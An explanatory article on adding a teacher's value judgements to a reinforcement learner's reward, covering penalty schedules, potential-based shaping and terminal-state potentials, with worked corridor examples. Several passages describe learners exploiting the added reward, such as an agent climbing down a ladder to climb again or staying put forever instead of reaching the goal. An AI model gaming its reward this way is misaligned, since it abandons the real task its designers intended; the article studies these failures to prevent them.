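# Adding a teacher's value judgements to a reinforcement learner's reward, and how the added reward can be exploited

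## What does it mean to put a teacher's judgement into the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour produces the largest total. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go at a superhuman level, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

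The method is slow, and often a person or an already trained program knows how to do the task. One way to use this knowledge is to turn the expert's judgements of the new program's actions into numbers and add them to the score. This is a form of *reward shaping*. It can shorten training considerably, but it can also produce a program that is very good at earning the added reward and has stopped doing the task.

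From here on, the expert is the *teacher* and the program in training is the *learner* (many papers write "student"). The *advice term* is the amount the teacher's judgement contributes to the reward, and the *shaped reward* is the original reward plus the advice term.

### States, rewards and values

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the learner is in some *state*, the description of the situation available to it, such as a position on a grid or the text written so far. It picks an *action*, then receives a new state and a number called the *task reward*, which defines what counts as doing well. The learner's *policy* gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. An *episode* is one run through the task, ending in a *terminal state*, after which there is no further reward.

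The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps later counts γ^k as much. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ at 1, rewards are not discounted. The learner aims to maximize the expected return, so it can be right to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

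Most algorithms estimate returns. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. When the teacher is a trained program, its judgement is usually one of these quantities.

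Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the simplest algorithm that will do for the examples to come. The learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The first two terms in the bracket, the reward plus the discounted value of the best entry for s′, give a new estimate of the action's value. The whole bracket is the difference between that estimate and the old entry, and the step size α sets how much of that difference to correct. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the values of the best possible policy.

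### A corridor with five cells

In this example, a learner moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal at cell 4. The actions are left, stay and right, and a step left from cell 0 leaves the learner where it is. Every action has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

We can find the best values by working backwards from the goal. A step right from cell 3 reaches the goal with a reward of 0, so V(3) = 0. A step right from cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to cell 3, so V(2) = −1 + V(3) = −1. In the same way, V(1) = −2 and V(0) = −3.

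An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the cell it leads to. In cell 2, going right gives −1 + V(3) = −1, staying gives −1 + V(2) = −2, and going left gives −1 + V(1) = −3.

| Cell | Left | Stay | Right | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Relative to the best policy, going right always has an advantage of 0 and staying has −1. Going left has −2, except in cell 0, where it has −1 because the wall keeps the learner in place.

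Q-learning finds these numbers without anyone calculating them beforehand. If the table starts at zero and α is 0.5, the learner's first step right from cell 2 makes the bracket −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, so the entry drops to −0.5. Repeating the step lowers it to −0.75, then −0.875. The entry approaches −1, where the bracket is zero and the correction stops.

### Why the task reward alone teaches slowly

A five-cell corridor is easy to learn, but the table fills in slowly if it starts again from zeros and the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, with some discounting. Until the learner happens to reach cell 4, the bracket in every update is 0 + 0 − 0, so the table doesn't change. The first arrival changes only the entry for going right in cell 3. If the learner then walks straight down the corridor each time, the second arrival changes the entry for going right in cell 2, and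 the table holds no preference in cell 0 until after the fourth arrival.

Reaching the reward for the first time is the hardest part. Suppose that any wrong action sent the learner back to the start. A learner choosing at random among three actions would make four correct moves in a row once in 81 tries, but twenty in a row only about once in 3.5 billion. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the path to a reward is long and specific, the learner usually wanders without any signal or settles into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

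A reward can be sparse because few actions earn it or because it arrives late, and these are separate problems. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which they could vary each separately. An agent chases a target through a space of several dimensions over several time steps, and nearly all the reward depends on finishing close to the target. When the agent's first guess lies well outside the rewarded zone, training time grows roughly as the exponential of the squared distance between guess and target. It also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding time steps has little effect. The agent learns to reach the target, then spends a comparatively short extra phase straightening its route.

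Late reward may still make learning harder than this result suggests. Vastola and Rajan follow the average update over many episodes, which removes the sampling noise, and that noise is a large part of why it is hard to tell which of fifty actions earned a reward that came at the end. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study the question statistically. They construct a task only two steps long, with a reward function of d dimensions. A learner that sees only the total reward at the end needs a number of episodes exponential in d, while one that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of d². They also give an algorithm that can learn from end-of-episode reward across a broad class of tasks, using a number of episodes that grows with the cube of the episode's length. Late reward is therefore often manageable but occasionally makes learning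 impractical, and the length of the task doesn't predict which will happen.

Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix real bugs in software repositories. The training compared several attempts at the same bug, but in nearly every group all the attempts scored zero, which left nothing to reinforce. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The mean reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 when the run stopped at step 146. Earlier fixes had made the training stable, but the model still had too few successes to learn from. Each attempt also received a single reward for its ten or so commands, which did not distinguish the useful commands from the useless ones.

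A teacher that comments on each step would help with both problems. The learner gets each comment immediately and can use it to tell better actions from worse ones long before the goal is within reach. A teacher with the table above could mark a step left from cell 0 as a mistake on the learner's first move.

### Naming an action, showing the task, changing the reward

Broadly, a teacher can pass on what it knows by naming an action for the learner to take, demonstrating the task, or altering the reward. Surveys divide the field slightly differently. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) reports a common division into advice, evaluative feedback and demonstration, while *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies help by where it enters: the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the single decision. The teacher's knowledge can be the same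 in every case. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020) points out that the advice attached to a state may be a recommended action or an additional scalar reward. From the row for cell 2, a teacher could extract "go right" or "left is 2 worse than the best".

The standard treatment of naming actions is the teacher-student framework in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013). The teacher is a program with a fixed, already learned policy. It observes the learner's states and actions, and up to n times, it can name the action it would take. It cannot inspect or change the learner's internals, so the two can run different algorithms and represent the world differently, as long as they share a set of actions. The learner's algorithm treats the advised action as a lucky random exploration step.

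When a teacher can give only a limited amount of advice, it matters when they give it. Torrey and Taylor measure the importance of a state by the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values there. In the corridor the gap is 2 everywhere except cell 0, where it is 1, so saving advice for particular states would gain little. In Pac-Man, where one wrong turn beside a ghost can end the game, the gap varies widely between states. They gave Pac-Man teachers 1,000 pieces of advice, roughly half the number of steps in a single well-played episode, and that was enough to speed up learning. For learners with the better of two sets of input features, giving all the advice at the start had no significant effect, but saving it for important states did. Correcting only the learner's mistakes worked better still, but it requires the learner to announce each action in advance. The gains were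 smaller in Mountain Car, an easier control problem.

Some of these teachers were weaker than their pupils could become. With advice aimed at mistakes, the pupils still benefited, and then overtook them.

Action advice requires some extra components around the learner, and newer methods require more. Ordinary versions use each piece of advice once, then discard it. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, store it instead. Their learner takes the advised action and stores it with a compressed record of the last 16 states. When no new advice is available, it searches for similar situations and, if the stored actions agree well enough, reuses them with a probability that starts at 80% and declines. This improved learning early in training, most clearly in the more complex environments. The method also requires training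 an encoder beforehand and setting several thresholds.

Demonstrations require less of the teacher, which only has to do the task while the learner watches or trains on the recording. But a demonstration shows only what the teacher did. From cell 0, it shows four steps right, but not how much worse it is to go left or how to recover after doing so. Training directly on a teacher's recorded experience also requires the learner to represent states exactly as the teacher does, which Torrey and Taylor wanted to avoid.

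Changing the reward is the approach of Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*. Reid's complaint about the teacher-student framework is that it makes advice a special case, something outside the ordinary exchange of actions, states and rewards. If the advice arrives as part of the reward, the special case disappears. Write F for the advice term (in Reid's experiments mostly a penalty on actions to which the teacher gives low values) and the update becomes

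$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + F + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Only F is new. The table, the exploration and the step size stay the same, and the same change to the reward works for a learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. The method is attractive because anyone with a working reinforcement learner can add a teacher without changing the learning algorithm. However, the teacher may have to judge every step, and Reid sets aside the question of an advice budget.

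### The learner maximises the sum

Reid's complaint is a little unfair to Torrey and Taylor, whose learners ran standard algorithms with minimal changes. The more important difference is how bad advice affects the learner. Suppose a teacher in the corridor wrongly favours staying in cell 2. If it names the action, the learner stays and receives −1, and over time its entry for staying falls to −2, below the −1 for going right. Once the teacher stops advising, the learner walks to the goal, because it was learning from the task reward all along. If the teacher instead adds 2 to the reward for staying, each stay earns a net +1, and a learner that maximises its reward perfectly will remain in cell 2 for as long as the episode lasts.

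Adding an advice term to the reward changes what the learner is trying to maximise, whereas naming an action changes what it tries. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes classical shaping as a supplement to the task reward, with the original objective still used for evaluation. So the learner trains on the task reward plus the advice term, r + F, while its designers grade it on r. The learner combines r and F into a single number before it computes the bracket in the update, so whether the teacher meant F as a hint, a warning or a mild preference doesn't affect the result.

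Even a competent teacher's values may be inaccurate for the learner. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observe that a teacher's action values are accurate only if the learner goes on to follow the teacher's policy. The −3 for stepping left from cell 2 is accurate only if the learner then turns round at once and walks straight to the goal. A beginner will probably take longer and incur a larger total penalty. The paper discusses advice that names an action, but adding the teacher's values to the reward builds in the same assumption.

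*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small example from the video game Kangaroo. The experimenters raised the learner's value estimates for climbing while it was on a ladder, which changed Q rather than the reward. They expected it to learn faster, but it began going down the ladder so that it could climb up again.

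## How is a teacher's value function turned into penalties?

The most direct method is to compare each action the learner takes with the teacher's ranking of the actions in that state, and penalize the learner for a bad choice. Reid implemented this in a small grid world where a hunter chases a prey that moves at random. The hunter can step in four directions and receives its own coordinates and the prey's. As in the corridor, each step has a reward of −1 until the hunter reaches its goal, in this case landing on the prey, which has a reward of 0.

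The teacher is an ordinary Q-learner, trained first for 20,000 episodes with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting. Reid then freezes its table. A new learner starts with its own table. After each of its moves, the program looks up the current state in the teacher's table, calculates a penalty for the chosen action and subtracts it from the task reward. The learner makes its usual update using the result, and the teacher affects it in no other way.

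### Three penalty schedules

Reid tried three rules for the size of the penalty. Write Q_T for the teacher's frozen table and C for the penalty weight. The *any-but-best* schedule charges a fixed amount for every action except the teacher's favourite:

$$p(s,a) = C \ \text{ if } a \neq \arg\max_b Q_T(s,b), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The *worst-only* schedule charges the same amount, but only for the action at the bottom of the teacher's ranking:

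$$p(s,a) = C \ \text{ if } a = \arg\min_b Q_T(s,b), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The *proportional* schedule charges according to how much the teacher thinks the action loses:

$$p(s,a) = C\,[\max_b Q_T(s,b) - Q_T(s,a)]$$

In each case the learner trains on r − p. Suppose the teacher in the corridor has learned the correct table, and C is 10, as in Reid's main experiments. The penalties in cell 2 are then:

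| Action | Teacher's value | Any-but-best | Worst-only | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Left | −3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The task reward is −1 for all three actions, so a beginner with an empty table and a step size of 0.5 learns nothing from trying each of them once, because every entry becomes −0.5. With the proportional penalty, the same three tries give −0.5 for right, −5.5 for staying and −10.5 for left, which is the correct order. The any-but-best schedule gives −0.5, −5.5 and −5.5, which identifies the best action but doesn't show which mistake is worse. Worst-only gives −0.5, −0.5 and −5.5, so the learner avoids going left but has to learn from the task reward that staying wastes time.

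These penalties are large for such a small task. Walking the whole corridor gives a return of −3, so a single wasted step under the any-but-best schedule loses more reward than three complete walks. The proportional schedule is at least based on the teacher's estimate of the real loss, multiplied by C. Even with C at 1, the learner would lose reward for a mistake twice, once through the penalty and again through the extra steps. With C at 10, the best return available after staying in cell 2 falls from −2 to −12, and after going left from −3 to −23. Going right still leads to −1, so the gaps between the actions become eleven times as wide.

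If the teacher always takes its highest-valued action, max Q_T(s, b) is its state value, V_T(s), and the proportional penalty is C times the negative of the teacher's advantage. The largest penalty it can impose in a state is C times Torrey and Taylor's gap between the best and the worst action. In the corridor, this maximum is 20, except in cell 0, where it is 10.

### Equally good actions

The formulas with argmax and argmin assume a single best or worst action. In cell 0 of the corridor, staying and going left both have value −4, because the wall makes them the same move. A program that picks the first of the lowest entries will give one action a penalty of 10 and the other none. A program that compares each action's value with the lowest value will penalize both.

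A tie for best action does more damage, because the learner is then penalized for a correct choice. In an open grid with a fixed goal two cells up and two cells to the right, for example, six equally good routes reach the goal in four steps. If the teacher's program breaks ties by always choosing "up", the any-but-best schedule leaves one route free of penalties and adds a penalty of at least 10 to each of the other five.

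Exact ties between equally good moves are probably rare in a table like Reid's, because the prey moves at random and the step size never shrinks, so the teacher's estimates keep fluctuating until they are frozen. The any-but-best schedule gives the full penalty for even a tiny difference in value, while the proportional schedule gives a penalty of 0.2 for a difference of 0.02. Reid suspects that learners on the any-but-best schedule stopped improving early because of penalties for harmless or even useful departures from the teacher's policy.

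Some teachers represent ties explicitly. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods for passing one program's behaviour to another, turns a Q table into a policy by dividing the probability equally among all the actions that share the highest value. A penalty on every action outside that set would not apply to any of the six routes, but it would still apply to actions valued only slightly below the best.

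### What each schedule asks of the teacher

For the any-but-best schedule, the teacher only has to identify the best action in each state, so it doesn't need numerical values. The worst-only schedule requires it to identify the worst action, which a teacher is less likely to know. For example, someone who drives a route every day may not know which wrong turn would be the worst. The proportional schedule requires reasonably accurate values for both the chosen action and the best one.

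Reid rejects the proportional schedule for settings where it is important to limit communication, because it requires advice at every step, and considers worst-only the most useful of the three. The schedules differ less than this suggests, since all three require somebody to check every action. If silence means "no penalty", the teacher sends penalties on exactly the same steps under the proportional schedule as under any-but-best, because both penalize every action except the best. A learner choosing at random among four actions, with no ties, would receive a penalty on three steps in four under either of these schedules, and on one step in four under worst-only. Under all three, penalties become less frequent as the learner improves.

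Penalties have a practical advantage when the teacher is a person. Action advice aimed at mistakes needs a learner that announces its moves before making them, and Fachantidis and colleagues point out that nobody could expect this of a person playing a video game with a hint system. A penalty comes after the move, so the teacher only has to watch. This advantage matters little when the teacher is a table in the same computer, because a lookup takes almost no computation.

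### Errors in the printed formulas

The formulas above correct two slips in Reid's paper, which prints "max" and "min" in the two fixed penalties where it needs "argmax" and "argmin". Max gives the highest value in a row, while argmax gives the action that has that value. As printed, the any-but-best rule compares an action, which Reid codes as a whole number from 0 to 3, with a value that is zero or negative. The two almost never match, so the rule would almost always penalise the action, even when it is the best one. For the same reason, the worst-only rule would almost never penalise anything.

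The sign of the proportional penalty is a more serious problem for anyone who copies the formula into a program. Reid defines the penalty as C(Q_T(s, a) − max Q_T(s, b)), which is never positive, and then subtracts it from the reward, so any nonzero penalty raises the reward. In cell 2 with C at 10, going right would still earn −1, but staying would earn −1 + 10 = 9 and going left would earn −1 + 20 = 19, so the learner would do best by never reaching the goal.

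The experiments almost certainly used the right sign, since the paper describes the term as an additional cost and learners trained with it improved quickly. The sign error in the printed formulas probably comes from mixing two conventions. The text describes augmenting the reward by −10, which means adding a negative number, while the equations subtract a positive one. The proportional formula follows the first convention, and the line that applies it follows the second.

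### Rewarding a change in the teacher's value

A teacher can also judge where an action leads, without ranking the actions at all. It scores the state before the action and the state after it, and the learner receives the difference on top of the task reward:

$$r + \gamma V_T(s') - V_T(s)$$

Czarnecki and colleagues write this without the discount factor because they set γ to 1 in most of their theory. Their summary table uses the learner's own value for V(s), but the text and the proof use the teacher's value for both terms. They stress that the task reward has to stay in the sum. A state's value includes only future rewards, so it drops when the learner collects one. Without the task reward, the change in value would penalize the learner for succeeding.

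In cell 2 of the corridor, the teacher's value is −1. Going right leads to cell 3, with a value of 0, so the advice term is +1 and the total is −1 + 1 = 0. Staying leaves the value unchanged, so the total is −1. Going left leads to cell 1, with a value of −2, so the advice term is −1 and the total is −2.

The totals 0, −1 and −2 are the advantages of the three actions, because the teacher's Q estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracting V(s) turns that into an advantage. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) states the general result in terms of costs, which a learner minimises. The shaped cost of an action is, on average, the expert's "disadvantage" for it. If the expert is optimal, the lowest achievable shaped cost is 0 from every state, and the best policy is to choose the action with the lowest immediate shaped cost. A learner in the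 corridor could therefore consider only the immediate shaped reward. All three actions in cell 2 earn the same immediate task reward, but the best one has the highest shaped reward.

Czarnecki and colleagues make a similar point in their Proposition 4. If the teacher is optimal, an action that leaves the optimal path is penalized immediately, with a total reward below the task reward, while an action that stays on the path receives exactly the task reward. Their proof assumes that the teacher's value stays constant along the optimal path, which is true only while the task reward is zero.

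The corridor breaks that assumption. Each step right raises the value by 1, because one fewer step with a reward of −1 remains. Going right from cell 2 therefore totals 0, which is more than its task reward of −1, while staying totals −1, the same as its task reward. If the proposition is read literally, staying would count as optimal. Comparing the totals with 0 fixes this, because an optimal action then totals 0 and any other action totals less, whatever the task reward for each step.

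The proposition fits the sparse version of the corridor better, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.9, the teacher's values are 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. From cell 2, going right gives a total of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, the same as its task reward. Staying gives −0.09 and going left gives −0.171. Only the last step departs from the proposition's wording, because the learner receives the reward of 1 but the value falls from 1 to 0, so the total is again 0.

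### Penalties and value changes compared

The proportional penalty and the change in value both come from the teacher's advantage, but they change the task differently. The penalty adds C times the advantage to a reward that the learner still collects in full, which is why it widened the gaps in cell 2. The change in value leaves the gaps at 1 and 2 but lets the learner encounter them immediately. It is a form of potential-based shaping, with the teacher's value as the potential, and under certain conditions it leaves the best policy unchanged.

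With state values, the teacher also needs to give only one number per state instead of one per action, and it doesn't have to be a Q-learner. Sun and colleagues estimate the value function from recorded expert demonstrations. Another early approach, which Bahrpeyma traces to a 2007 paper by Bhaskara Marthi, solves a simplified version of the task and uses the solution's values as the potential.

The disadvantage is that the total is noisy. In Reid's game, the hunter may make the right move, towards the prey, just as the prey steps away. The teacher's value then doesn't rise, and the total is below 0. If the prey steps closer instead, the total is above 0. These errors cancel out over many attempts. A penalty from the Q table avoids them because the table already averages over what the prey might do.

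A recent use of the value change has a language model as the teacher. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, train models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with help from models of 7 or 8 billion. The state is the text so far, and an action adds one token, a word or a piece of a word. The teacher has no separate value function, so they calculate one from the scores it assigns to every possible next token, which they treat as Q values:

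$$V_T(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp(Q_T(s,a)/\beta)$$

This value is a softened maximum of the token scores. With β at 1, if the only token worth considering has a score of 2, the value is 2. Adding a second token with a score of 1 raises it to about 2.3. A point in the text with several promising continuations therefore scores higher than one with only one. Kwon and colleagues multiply the change in this value by a weight and add it to the reward implied by people's preferences between pairs of answers. They decided against adding the teacher's Q values or log-probabilities directly, because terms that depend on the action can change which policy is best.

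### When the teacher has only a policy

Sometimes the teacher's choices are available but its values are not. The teacher may have learned with a different algorithm, or on a related task with a different reward. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, start by rewarding the learner with the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action. Their teachers always choose the same action in a given state, so this reward is 1 if the learner takes that action and 0 otherwise.

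Brys and colleagues wanted to use a potential for its theoretical guarantee, so they did not add this number directly to the task reward. Adding it directly would be the any-but-best schedule with a bonus for agreeing in place of the penalty. They tried the obvious potential, which is agreement itself, defined on a state and action together, and found it inferior. The advice term is then the next pair's potential minus the current one's. In the corridor without discounting, a learner that goes right twice receives 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step, so continued agreement earns nothing. A learner that goes left and then right receives 1 − 0 = 1 for the step left.

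The version they adopted learns the potential. Alongside its main table, the learner keeps a second one, Φ, and trains it on the agreement reward with the sign reversed. It uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action actually taken next instead of the best one. The advice term is then

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Suppose the learner in the corridor goes right at every later step. Without discounting, Φ for going right settles at −1 in cell 3, which is next to the goal, −2 in cell 2 and −3 in cell 1. A step right from cell 2 earns −1 − (−2) = 1. A step left from cell 2 gets no agreement reward and leads to cell 1, so its Φ is −3, the same as for going right from cell 1, and it earns −3 − (−3) = 0. The rewards computed from the second table therefore match the original 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement.

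The potential Φ was meant to keep the added reward from changing the best policy, but the underlying method doesn't guarantee this. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tested it in a grid of four cells with advice that favoured moves away from the goal, and the learner never settled on the shortest route. Waiting for Φ to settle doesn't help, because the learner then just receives the original advice reward. Their corrected version kept the best policy but no longer sped up learning. The construction still shows how to make a potential from a teacher's behaviour alone, and it works well when the teacher comes from a different task. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley along one axis, and the learner had to do it along two. Brys and colleagues applied the teacher's policy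 to each axis separately and averaged the results, so the agreement reward could be 0, ½ or 1.

More recent systems often reward the learner for agreeing with the teacher, without using a potential function. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) compares ways to train software to defend a simulated computer network. It adds a fixed amount to the reward when the learner takes the recommended action, and a smaller amount when the learner picks a machine that the recommendation concerns. This gives partial credit without requiring any values from the teacher. The added reward either stops abruptly or fades during training.

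The weight can also depend on how the learner is doing. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. Their teacher learned in a simpler setting, where its only reward was the distance it moved at each step. The teacher's values would therefore measure distance travelled, which is not what the learner needs to maximise, but its driving is still a useful guide. The advice term measures how closely the learner's action matches the teacher's policy. The weight on this term rises when the learner keeps too little distance from other cars, and falls again as the learner comes within the safety limit.

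## When does the added signal leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Going right stayed the best action in the corridor under both the proportional penalty and the change in the teacher's value, but that teacher knew the corridor perfectly. A designer with a less reliable teacher would want an advice term that cannot change the best policy, whatever values the teacher gives.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that an advice term can leave the best policies unchanged. They assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and set the advice term for a move from s to s′ to the discounted change in potential, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For any choice of potentials, a policy is best for the shaped reward exactly when it is best for the task reward. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added term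 has this guarantee. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, traces a result similar to the first of these back to Porteus in 1975.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. Every state in the middle enters the total twice. The step into s₃, for example, adds γΦ(s₃), and because this is the third step its reward counts γ² as much, which makes γ³Φ(s₃). The step out of s₃ subtracts Φ(s₃), and that reward counts γ³ as much. The two amounts cancel, and the same happens at every other state except the first and the last. If F₀ is the advice term for the first step, F₁ the one for the second, and so on, the discounted total is

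$$F_0+\gamma F_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1} = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the last state has a potential of zero, the advice for the whole episode adds up to −Φ(s₀). The learner does not control where it starts, so the advice shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In a task that never ends, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to physics, where the potential energy gained on a walk over hills depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

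In the corridor, with the teacher's values as potentials, the advice comes to 3 on every route from cell 0 to the goal:

| Route from cell 0 | Task return | Total advice | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| One wasted turn staying in cell 2 | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| One step left from cell 2, then back | −5 | 3 | −2 |

The same argument works from any state and for any policy. An action's value under the shaped reward is its value under the task reward minus Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action in the state, the advantages don't change. This matters in practice because learners seldom find the exact best policy. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

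The γ in the advice term has to be the learner's discount factor. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 but a designer leaves γ out of the advice term, so that F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Stepping from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 adds 10. Stepping back subtracts 10, but this happens one step later, so it is discounted to 9. Each round trip therefore adds 1, and the learner can repeat it. With γ included, the step up adds only 9 and the step back still subtracts a discounted 9, so the round trip adds nothing.

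### Loops can earn advice reward at every step

Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem only rules out raising the total return by looping, and that single steps around a loop may well have positive advice terms. This corrects the summary people sometimes give, that a loop earns no shaping reward. In the corridor, stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 earns +1, and stepping back earns −1.

With discounting, the added reward can be positive on every step of a loop. In the version of the corridor where the only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, suppose γ is 0.9 and every cell has a potential of −10 except the goal, which has 0. A learner that stays in a cell outside the goal receives an added reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every turn. If it stays forever, its discounted total is 10.

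A learner that stands still in cell 3 earns advice reward worth 10. Stepping into the goal in cell 4 earns the same advice reward at once (0 + 10 = 10), plus the task reward of 1. Finishing is therefore worth 11 and standing still is worth 10, a difference of 1, the same as in the original task.

### Terminal states need a potential of zero

If the goal also has a potential of −10, like every other cell, the step into it earns only 1 in advice, or 2 with the task reward, while standing still is still worth 10. The best policy for the shaped reward is therefore never to finish, even though a constant potential favours no state over another.

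The leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) can change the best behaviour because it depends on which terminal state the learner reaches and how soon, and the learner's actions affect both. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Both are one step from a state with potential 0, so the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The goal with no task reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every discount factor used in practice is higher than that.

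Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined at goal states, which is reasonable because the learner takes no actions after reaching one. But Grześ points out that the goal's potential still enters the shaping reward for the step into the goal. He had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for that step to zero, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state before the goal. Setting the potential of the final state itself to zero solves the problem, because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the learner has gained or lost along the way.

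The rule applies to any state where an episode stops, even if the program cut the run short after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. The one exception is that, without discounting, all terminal states may share any constant potential, because the leftover term is then the same for every policy.

A teacher's value table usually meets the condition automatically, because no reward follows a terminal state, so its value is zero. A neural network trained to estimate potentials doesn't automatically output zero there, and Bahrpeyma notes that the designer has to set the terminal potential to zero explicitly. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. A small model that handles both images and text compares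 pairs of pictures and picks the one closer to the goal. They train a second model on these choices, restrict its score to the range from 0 to 0.9, and use that as the potential, setting it to zero wherever an episode ends. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the learner still receives at least 0.1 on the final step.

Müller and Kudenko argue that the small model's mistakes can only reduce how much the advice speeds up learning, and cannot make a worse policy optimal. For a fixed potential, this follows directly from the theorem, which holds whether or not the potentials are accurate. They revise their potential during training, which requires an extended version of the proof.

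### A head start in disguise

Advice from a potential can help a learner even though it always adds up to the same amount. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for learners that use a table, the advice has the same effect as changing the table's starting values. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the advice and one that doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, make identical corrections to their tables throughout training.

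The proof compares the brackets in their Q-learning updates. For the learner with advice, the bracket is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The other learner's entries are higher by the potential of their state, so its bracket is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)]$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. If the tables differ by exactly Φ before an update, they still do after it.

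Suppose both learners in the corridor use a step size of 0.5. The learner with advice starts with a table of zeros. When it stays in cell 2, its bracket is −1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −1, so its entry for staying falls from 0 to −0.5. The other learner starts with −1 for every action in cell 2, the teacher's value for that cell. When it stays, its bracket is −1 + (−1) − (−1) = −1, so its entry falls from −1 to −1.5. For going right, both brackets are 0 and neither entry changes. After trying both actions once, each learner's entry for going right is 0.5 higher than its entry for staying.

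Most rules for choosing actions depend only on such differences. Examples are always taking the action with the highest entry, usually taking that action but occasionally moving at random, and choosing actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their entries. Under any of these rules, the two learners also behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that anyone using a table should set its starting values instead of changing the reward.

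The equivalence gives another reason for setting the potential to zero at terminal states. Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero, so there is no entry there to initialise.

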